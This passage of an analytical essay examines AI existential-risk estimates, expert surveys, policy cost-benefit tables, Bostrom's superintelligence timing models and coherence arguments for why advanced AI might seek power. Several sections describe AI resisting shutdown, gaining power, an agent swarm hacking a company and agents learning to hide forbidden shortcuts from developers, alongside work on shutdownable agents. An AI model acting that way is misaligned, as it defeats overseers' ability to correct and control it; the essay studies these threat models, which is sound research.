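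Low response rates leave room for a large bias. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered some version of the AI Impacts question in 2024, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, which is about 760 people, or 4% of everyone invited. The other invited researchers may hold similar views, but the survey can't show it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 round because many of its questions were written from a doomer's perspective. If others refused for the same reason, the published median is too high. Nearly all participants were asked the extinction questions, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out in response to a separate criticism that only a handful were.

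### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 completed his survey. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other see AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

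Safety researchers disagreed more strongly than other respondents with the claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average was 1.3, compared with 2.9 for academics. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew nothing about it beyond the name. In his abstract, he says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit this figure. He takes the finding as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But people who find the risk plausible are also more likely to read about it, so their knowledge may result from their concern. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most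 of them from a single fellowship programme. These researchers knew less about ordinary machine learning than the other respondents did.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures to each new danger. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, and that a single failure could be irreversible.

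The two men make different predictions, so new evidence could in principle settle much of their disagreement, but the 2022 tournament suggests that argument alone won't.

### When the number changes the decision

People care about p(doom) because a higher figure would justify larger sacrifices, so a risk analyst quoted in the AI researcher Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends first working out how high it would have to be to justify a given sacrifice. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) asked the public a similar question. Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction this century, but thought the odds would have to be around 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority.

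The same method works for a single policy. Suppose a government is considering a rule that delays the most powerful AI systems, and is willing to pay up to $1 million to save a life. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,300 present lives in expectation, so lowering it by one in a hundred saves 83 million. The next table gives the cost per life saved at three possible prices for the rule.

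| Cost of the rule | Per life, if risk falls by 1 in a million | Per life, if risk falls by 1 in 100 | Smallest reduction worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $120,000 | $12 | 1 in 8.3 million |
| $1 trillion | $120 million | $12,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| $500 trillion | $60 billion | $6 million | 1 in 17 |

If the rule costs $1 billion, it is worth adopting on either estimate, so two officials who disagree by a factor of 10,000 can both vote for it. If it costs $500 trillion, both should vote against it. At $1 trillion, however, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

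The result also depends on what else the money could buy. A donor who can save a life with bednets for $5,000 should not spend $1 billion on promoting the rule unless it lowers the risk by at least one in 41,500. The donor's decision therefore depends on which of the two estimates is used, but the government's does not.

Most people estimate the reduction by starting from p(doom) and guessing what share of it a policy would remove. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk, the $1 trillion version is worthwhile whenever p(doom) is above 0.12%. The estimates of the whole middle half of AI experts in the 2022 tournament were above that, and so was the median superforecaster's. If the rule removes a hundredth, p(doom) has to be above 1.2%, so the rule is worthwhile by the median AI expert's estimate but not by the median superforecaster's. Guesses about how well the policy would work matter as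 much as p(doom) but have even less research behind them.

A given p(doom) doesn't commit anyone to a policy. The researchers whose median p(doom) was 10% in December 2024 split almost evenly when AI Impacts asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

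### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of forecasting answer that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on one. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a degree of belief needs no record of past frequencies. A government that rejects the $1 billion rule because it costs too much acts as if the rule would lower the risk by less than one in 8.3 million. That figure is only an upper limit, but it is still a claim about probability, and the government has no better evidence for it than the forecasters have for theirs.

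Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they think those who want to restrict what others may do must justify the probabilities they use. They also think governments should prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Their position rests on a principle about political legitimacy, which better statistics would not refute. But the principle is less neutral than it seems, because allowing a company to build a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

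Weak evidence for a risk does not show that the risk is small. A reader commenting on the essay points out that uncertainty affects both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the danger from AI, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Someone who finds a flaw in the argument for a 10% risk should return to the probability they held before hearing it, which need not be zero.

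Some claims deserve a probability close to zero even when nobody can calculate it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, although its probability can't be calculated. Anyone defending the argument for AI risk therefore needs a reason to treat AI differently. There are a few. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts how a swarm of about 700 AI agents hacked into another company that summer. An incident like this doesn't yield a probability of extinction, but nothing comparable has happened with aliens.

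Low estimates can also mislead. Another comment on the essay points out that it is unclear what precautions p(doom) assumes people will take, and one of Hanania's readers suspects that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or severely limit the technology. If so, their forecasts are not evidence that limits are unnecessary. The Delphi study avoids this problem by asking about two scenarios. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and five with practical mitigations in place.

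Forecasters have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. If the early forecasts had been unbiased, the date should have moved later about as often as earlier. It moved earlier every time, which suggests that researchers kept underestimating progress. Faster progress probably raises the risk because it leaves less time to make AI safe, but the changes in the forecasts don't show by how much.

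Even these dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the latest survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones are more useful, because people can soon check them. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Checking such forecasts can show who understands AI progress, but not who is right about extinction.

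### A range in place of a number

According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He also said that 10% did not seem unreasonable. An imprecise probability, which is a range of values with no claim that any one of them is the best, can express both thoughts. You might say, for example, that the risk is between 0.001% and 10%.

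Expected utility theory requires a single probability, so a range calls for a different criterion. The most cautious one recommends an option only if it does better at every probability in the range. Suppose again that the government's rule would remove a tenth of the risk, so the reduction lies between one in a million and one in a hundred. By this criterion, the government should adopt the rule if it costs $1 billion and reject it if it costs $500 trillion. If it costs $1 trillion, the government may do either, because adopting the rule is better at one end of the range and worse at the other. The criterion reflects the uncertainty about the risk, but it gives no guidance in the only difficult case of the three.

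Another approach is to compare the worst expected result of each option. At a risk of 10%, doing nothing loses 830 million lives in expectation, worth $830 trillion at $1 million each. Adopting the $1 trillion rule reduces the total loss to $748 trillion, including the cost of the rule, so the government should adopt it. Now suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 10% but is unsure whether the rule would lower it by one in a hundred or one in a million. In the worst case, the government pays $1 trillion for almost no benefit, so it should do nothing. This approach therefore favours regulation when people are unsure how large the risk is, but opposes it when they are unsure how much the rule would reduce that risk.

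A government could also take a weighted average of the two ends, but that turns the range back into a single number, which the upper end dominates. The $1 trillion rule becomes worthwhile once the upper end has a weight of about 1.2%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. That gives a better picture of what someone believes, but an expected utility maximiser would still act on the average. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%, which is fifty times the lower figure.

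The ends of the range also need a defence. If the lower end is 0.0001% instead of 0.001%, the $1 billion rule might save only 830 lives in expectation, and it no longer does better at every probability in the range. The Nordic researchers who think too little is known to give any estimate might have to use a range that starts at zero. Under the cautious rule, no spending to reduce the risk would then be justified.

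## Wagers that point in opposite directions

A wager has to favour one act over another, and critics have long doubted that Pascal's does. The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. If any chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in the Christian God, it also justifies belief in any rival god who saves only his own followers, and nobody can follow them all. Philosophers call this the many-gods objection.

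As with Duff and Hájek's coin toss, infinite rewards make all these options equally good, however unlikely some of the gods are. But if two gods, A and B, have probabilities p_A and p_B and each offers a finite reward V, then:

EU(worship A) − EU(worship B) = (p_A − p_B) × V

If two gods offer the same finite reward for opposite choices, it is better to bet on the more probable god, and the wagers cancel only if the gods are equally probable. The stakes in most AI arguments are finite, so a critic who describes an opposite possibility must also show that it is about as probable as the original one.

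### Many muggers

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) apply the objection to Bostrom's dialogue. Their Pascal first assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He puts the chance of receiving x days of bliss at 1 / [1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)], which keeps the expected gain tiny. The mugger then claims that 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the expected gain becomes infinite. Pascal could make the probability fall faster as x grows, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

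A stranger offers Pascal a better defence by suggesting that one of the colleagues might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing to pay. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's story, absurd as it sounds. He had been counting fantastic rewards only for paying, when refusing could bring equally fantastic ones.

On Hiller and Hasan's view, a small probability is not enough reason to ignore a possibility. There must also be an overlooked possibility on the other side with the same expected value. The greenhouse gases from a frivolous drive do not meet this condition. The drive has a slight chance of making the world worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the driver should count the difference.

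The larger the promised reward, the more closely the two sides must match for Pascal to be right to refuse. Let p be the probability that he receives the promised V happy days if he pays, and p′ the probability if he refuses. By paying, he gains an expected (p − p′) × V happy days and gives up the one happy day that his wallet would buy. In Bostrom's story p is 10⁻¹⁶ and V is 10¹⁸, so refusing is right only if p′ is at least 99% of p. If V were a million times larger and p stayed the same, p′ could fall short of p by no more than one part in 100 million.

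Nobody can judge probabilities that finely. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to rank either side higher, so he should treat them as equal. They add that the demand for money is evidence against the mugger's powers, since someone able to hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need Pascal's wallet, and that this gives Pascal a reason to lean towards refusing.

### Whether the possibilities cancel for AI

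The value of an act depends on how much it changes the probability of each outcome. So even if utopia is as plausible a result of AI as armageddon, as Cohen thinks, the two don't cancel. If a safety test has three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe and one in a million of causing one, it saves an expected 16,600 people alive today, however likely utopia is.

For this kind of work, the evidence usually favours one direction. Engineers can explain how finding a fault before release prevents harm, whereas finding it would cause a catastrophe only by a roundabout route. Such routes exist. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, observes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A technique that halves the danger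 might lead a company to launch a system it would otherwise have held back. The possible benefits and harms therefore don't cancel automatically, but someone has to argue case by case which way the evidence points.

Slowing AI down is harder to assess. Its main drawback is that if advanced AI would cure diseases, people will die waiting for it, and critics did not invent this drawback just to offset the argument for slowing down.

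### Bostrom's case for speed

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom writes that without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, including unusual decision theories and trade between superintelligences.

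His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left (global life expectancy is 73, and the median age is a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

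(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%

If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

At the higher limit, the argument closely resembles Pascal's wager. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years in expectation, slightly more than a person could expect from a normal life. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure, because people who could copy their minds into computers might live vastly longer. If they lived for a million years, the limit would rise to 99.996%. The promise of a long enough life can therefore justify almost any risk of killing everyone, just as a large enough future population can justify almost any sacrifice to prevent extinction.

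Most of the paper is about a more realistic choice, how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In the basic version, each person has a constant annual risk of dying, m₀ = 1/40, which falls to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The probability of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year, at a continuous rate k. Waiting increases life expectancy until the probability of catastrophe reaches:

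P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and P* is 18.6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best plan is to wait eight months and then launch, with a nearly one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The next table lists some other delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Annual fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
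| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk hardly falls, waiting achieves little, and if it falls quickly, a short delay is enough.

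Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% annually, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and assumes that people are mildly reluctant to gamble with the years they have. With all three changes, the eight-month delay becomes 1.1 years and the risk at launch is still 17.9%. Discounting aside, a person with this reluctance would refuse a coin toss between death and twice their remaining years, but accept one between death and three times as many.

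In a further version, researchers make their fastest progress once they can study a finished system. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, and more slowly after that. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk of launching today would be 50%, and that risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years once it exists and launch at a risk of about 20%. If developers could also choose how quickly to build the system, they should build it at once and still pause, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if they had taken the five years and not paused.

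He doesn't think the models support any particular policy by themselves, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to the timing model

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #156 Part 2*, calls Bostrom's paper very bad. His main complaint is that it gives no value to future people. He agrees with another writer that someone who reasoned this way should accept worldwide infertility in exchange for one extra second of life for everyone alive. He also thinks Bostrom must have known people would read the paper as a call to accelerate AI development, regardless of its position on policy.

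Bostrom replied in an online discussion that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out. That is a fair reason to build the model, though it doesn't fully answer Jan Kulveit. Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people now alive want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. These are also interests of existing people, and counting only their life-years leaves these interests out. Bostrom does discuss love of one's children, but he thinks love of one's parents, which favours an earlier launch, roughly balances it.

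It is less clear how many people share the view. Mowshowitz cites a poll in which most respondents would accept a risk of less than 1%, and notes that almost nobody spends much of their wealth on anti-ageing research, though people may doubt that it would work. On the other side, a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* quotes a study by Schubert and colleagues, who found that when asked in the plainest terms, people don't consider human extinction uniquely bad.

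The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, rejects the conclusion even though he is one of the people the model is supposed to help. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. He calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

Mowshowitz also objects that the figure of 1,400 years makes no sense in this context and helped Bostrom get the answer he wanted. The 97% limit does depend heavily on that figure. The figure matters much less for timing, since cutting it to 140 years only lowers the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile from 18.6% to about 14%.

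The assumed death rate matters more. A constant annual risk of 1/40 implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, while the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay because most people with 40 years left are in little danger of dying soon. With the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, rising slowly as today's population ages, the best delay in the eight-month example becomes roughly ten years. So even someone who cares only about people alive now, and believes in the cure, may have reason to favor a much longer delay than those in the published tables.

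### Counting the deaths from a year's delay

The trade-off is easier to see if we count deaths and ignore how long people would live. About 60 million people die each year, out of 8.3 billion. Suppose that advanced AI will either kill everyone or end all other deaths, and that it will do so as soon as someone launches it. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives, and to save as many it must lower the probability of extinction by:

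60 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

(The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

If the risk is 10% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the first year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point. That saves 83 million lives and loses 60 million. In the fifth year the reduction is only 0.66 points, and further delay loses more lives than it saves. If the risk starts at 5%, even the first year of delay loses more lives than it saves.

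These results depend on who counts and on how likely the cure is:

| Who counts | Chance that AI ends all other deaths, if it doesn't kill everyone | Lives lost to a year's delay | Smallest reduction in risk worth the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 100% | 60 million | 1 in 140 |
| People alive now | 10% | 6 million | 1 in 1,400 |
| People alive now and 5 billion future people | 100% | 60 million | 1 in 220 |
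| People alive now and 10¹⁶ future people | 100% | 60 million | 1 in 170 million |

A delay that lowers the risk by one in 1,000 is a mistake in the first row but worthwhile in the second. Doubt about the cure is enough to reverse the answer, even without counting people not yet born. But delay does less harm only if AI might fail to find a cure, or if doctors would find one without it. Expecting a cure to take ten years to reach patients doesn't reduce the harm, because a year's delay still postpones it by a year.

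Counting future people also reverses the answer, if there are enough of them. Five billion future people, roughly the number Thorstad's constant-risk model gives for a population of a billion, barely change it. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶, almost any reduction in risk is worth a year's delay. Bostrom reached that conclusion in 2003, when he considered the astronomical waste of delay and still put safety first. In 2026 he again maximises expected value, but he gives nearly opposite advice because he has changed whose lives he counts.

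In Binder's model, the downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity before it can launch a safe AI. If those other dangers add up to 20% per century, or about 0.2% a year, and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until that risk is about 2%, compared with 18.6% in Bostrom's model with the same rate of safety progress. Counting future people therefore doesn't mean waiting forever, and Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

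### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume we know roughly what a delay would do. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we almost never know the full effects of our acts. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Almost anything we do changes who meets whom, and so who is born, and those people's acts have further effects for as long as humanity lasts. We can foresee only a tiny part of these effects. Cluelessness is the claim that the rest leave us unable to say which act is better.

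The reasoning behind the many-muggers defence also applies to the bandit. For all he knew, killing the woman was just as likely to lead to a tyrant as sparing her, so he could ignore both possibilities and be merciful. Hilary Greaves pointed out in 2016 that other cases are harder, because there are specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, bednets save children, but they may also change how fast a population grows, and people disagree about whether that is good or bad in the long run.

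A pause in AI development looks like one of the harder cases. It would give safety researchers more time, but Bostrom lists ways it could also increase the danger, such as pushing the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or letting faster chips pile up so that progress is explosive when it resumes. Suppose you know only that a year's pause would lower the risk of extinction by as much as two percentage points or raise it by as much as one. At one end of that range, the pause saves 166 million present lives and loses up to 60 million. At the other, it loses 83 million in addition to those 60 million. If you have no grounds for favouring any part of the range, you can't say whether to pause or whether to accelerate.

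The usual reply is that some effects are foreseeable enough. The driver in Hiller and Hasan's example can't trace what one trip's emissions will do, but climate science still gives more reason to expect harm than benefit. A rough estimate can also be enough. If a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by somewhere between one and three points, it would save more present lives than it would lose at every value in that range. Defenders of longtermism add that extinction is permanent, so the effect of preventing it won't fade or get lost among later events. This shows that the effect is large, but not whether a particular pause makes extinction more or less likely.

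The reply is most convincing when we can check an act's direction as we go. In his last model, Bostrom supposes that developers don't know how dangerous their system is, but can test it repeatedly and launch or wait depending on the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. Expected utility rises in all eight scenarios, but by at most 4%, because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and rather insensitive. The gain disappears if the developers would launch whatever the tests showed.

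## Whether advanced AI must act like an ideal utility maximiser

Bostrom's timing models take the probability that superintelligence kills everyone as an input. One long-standing reason for thinking that probability is high comes from decision theory, and it doesn't require knowing how engineers will build the system or what goal they will give it:

1. An agent with incoherent preferences will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and others can exploit this.
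2. A sufficiently capable AI will avoid such losses.
3. So it will act as if maximising expected utility.
4. For almost any goal, an agent that maximises expected utility does better by gaining power and resisting shutdown.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley traces the link between exploitation and expected utility to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky defends this link at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019).

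### A money pump with three pizzas

Suppose an agent has $100 and a mushroom pizza. It prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion, in each case by enough to pay a dollar for the swap. A trader offers these swaps in turn:

| Swap | Agent hands over | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mushroom pizza and $1 | Pineapple pizza | $99 |
| 2 | Pineapple pizza and $1 | Onion pizza | $98 |
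| 3 | Onion pizza and $1 | Mushroom pizza | $97 |

The agent liked every swap, but it now has the pizza it started with and $3 less. After 33 rounds it has a dollar left. Philosophers call this a money pump. Even without a trader, someone with circular preferences about which city to be in would waste time and money on taxi rides.

The agent can protect itself by ranking the pizzas. Any of the six orders works, and Yudkowsky accepts that the argument doesn't show which pizza a rational agent should like best. Likewise, a coherent AI could care about curing diseases, winning at chess or almost anything else.

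### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes

Expected utility also covers gambles, so it requires more than a consistent ranking of pizzas. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that you can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, satisfy four axioms.

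| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Between any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of Z replaces part of each |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a high enough chance of X (with Z otherwise) beats Y, and a low enough one does not |

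These axioms are enough to build the utility function. Suppose an agent likes pineapple pizza best, then onion, then mushroom. We can assign pineapple a utility of 1 and mushroom a utility of 0. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed onion pizza and a lottery that gives pineapple with probability p and mushroom otherwise. At some value of p, the agent is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, onion has a utility of 0.7, and independence ensures that the same number works in every other lottery.

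The theorem isn't about exploitation, so anyone who argues that an agent nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility has to show that violating any of the axioms leads to a loss. The pizza example shows this only for circular preferences, which are one way of violating transitivity.

Continuity is harder to defend by showing that anyone who violates it faces a guaranteed loss. Someone who would pay a penny to avoid any chance of hell, whether 10% or one in a billion, violates continuity, much as Pascal's infinite reward does. They may be overpaying, but the penny always buys a lower chance of hell, so they don't face a guaranteed loss.

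### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley concentrates on completeness. In one of his examples, you can have a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of ten dollars would make you prefer that pot. If you still don't prefer either after the dollar is added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. You may still have to choose one arbitrarily, but that doesn't make you indifferent.

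Thornley describes a money pump for such agents too, taken from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose you start with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers to swap them for the album, and you might accept, since you don't prefer what you have. Then they offer to swap the album for the egg without the dollar, and you might accept again. You end up with only the egg, which is worse than what you had at the start.

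However, your preferences don't make you accept both swaps, whereas the pizza owner preferred every swap. Thornley suggests never taking an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. You turned down the egg with the dollar, so you refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

He argues that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness without requiring the agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent prefers B to C, and passes up A in order to choose between them. The policy would force it to take C only if B were worse than A. C would then be worse than A too, because the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and the agent would not have passed up A for two worse options.

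The policy requires an agent to remember past offers, so two agents holding the same album may respond differently to the same egg, depending on what each turned down earlier. The policy also makes incomplete preferences hard to detect. If you keep the album, an observer could conclude that you rank the album above the egg, and would have to watch you in other situations to learn that you don't.

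A commenter on Thornley's essay objects to its title and supplies a theorem. Suppose an agent states what it would pay to move between any two possible worlds, and no sequence of moves can drain its money. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Thornley agrees that this is a theorem, but it only rules out cyclic preferences, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. They end up agreeing that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility to avoid certain losses, but that avoiding losses doesn't by itself make preferences complete. The argument that advanced AI must maximise expected utility therefore needs completeness as an extra premise, which many people who repeated the argument left out.

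*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, by Thornley and his co-authors, proposes making use of gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent would have no preference between a short run, in which someone shuts it down early, and a long one. It would still have preferences among runs of the same length, so it could do useful work, but it would have less reason to interfere with the off switch. Such an agent can't be represented as maximising expected utility. A designer might therefore want incomplete preferences, though companies would still have to find a way to produce them in their most capable systems.

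### Any behaviour can count as maximising something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to a later step. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he shows how to describe any agent as a maximiser. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less. A robot that constantly twitches therefore maximises a utility function, as does an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". The owner of the mushroom pizza does too, if it gets utility from swapping pizzas in a circle. In that case it has paid $3 for something it values more, so nobody has exploited it.

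Shah's construction works because the utility function is defined over whole histories, including the agent's own actions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem constrains behaviour more if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a particular time. But there is no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots. An AI accountant might refuse to falsify an entry because it cares about how it balances the books as well as whether they balance.

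Even if the first three steps of the argument were sound, the fourth would not follow, because the twitching robot maximises expected utility without seeking power. The usual warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster also fails for some utility functions. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and the designer wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which someone stubs their toe, the function is slightly wrong but the result is harmless.

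Shah argues that the danger from advanced AI depends on what people build, which can't be deduced from a theorem about coherence, but he doesn't conclude that such AI would be safe. He agrees that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he expects an agent with an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time.

### Why training might still produce goals

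The essay *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She describes a goal-directed agent as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and thinks coherence arguments imply some pressure towards behaving this way.

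Training is the most plausible source of this pressure. Suppose a company trains an AI agent by rewarding it when a program passes its tests or a customer's problem is solved. An agent that twitches, or uses up its budget going in circles, gets a low score, and training changes it until it does better. You can still invent a utility function that the twitching robot maximises, but training would remove the twitching. Competition between products could have a similar effect, because customers prefer agents that finish their tasks.

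This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Shah has shown that AI systems won't have goals. It also changes the argument, because the conclusion now depends on what developers reward. They can reward how an agent does a task as well as the result, for example by penalising it when it lies or exceeds its permissions. Such training could produce an agent that cares about outcomes but refuses some means of achieving them. However, developers only penalise what they notice, so an agent might learn to hide a forbidden shortcut instead of avoiding it.

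### How much incoherence would cost

A capable AI might also never become fully coherent because the benefits are too small. A money pump costs the agent nothing until somebody operates it. To do that, the pizza trader has to know the agent's preferences, own the pizzas and want to take advantage. Such a trader probably has easier ways to exploit the agent, and perfect coherence doesn't protect against most of them. An ideal maximiser can still believe a lie, give in to a threat or lose money to a better-informed investor.

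Successful organisations tolerate incoherence. Suppose a company has three directors who rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | X | Y | Z |
| Boris | Y | Z | X |
| Chen | Z | X | Y |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, so its preferences are circular, as in the pizza example. A rival could in theory charge the company for every change of plan. Yet companies in fiercely competitive markets still let directors decide by majority vote, presumably because the danger is slight or voting has other advantages.

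Coherence also takes effort. An agent that distinguishes just 50 yes-or-no facts about the world faces 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible combinations, and it can't work out the expected utility of every action across all of them. It has to simplify, and its simplifications may conflict. Instead of making it more coherent, its developers could spend the same effort making it better at medicine or finance.

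Incoherence can still cause harm. An AI that runs a supply chain will lose money if it keeps reversing its orders, and someone will fix it. The pressure to correct incoherence is strongest where a situation comes up often and mistakes do serious damage. It is therefore reasonable to expect capable AI to approximate a maximiser in its ordinary work, but there is less reason to expect coherence in a situation that training never covered, such as an opportunity to take over a country.

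### Testing language models for coherence

Experiments can partly answer how coherent present systems are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted utility functions to the answers. The functions fitted larger models' answers better. This is some evidence that coherence grows with scale, although the models tested are now well behind the best available.

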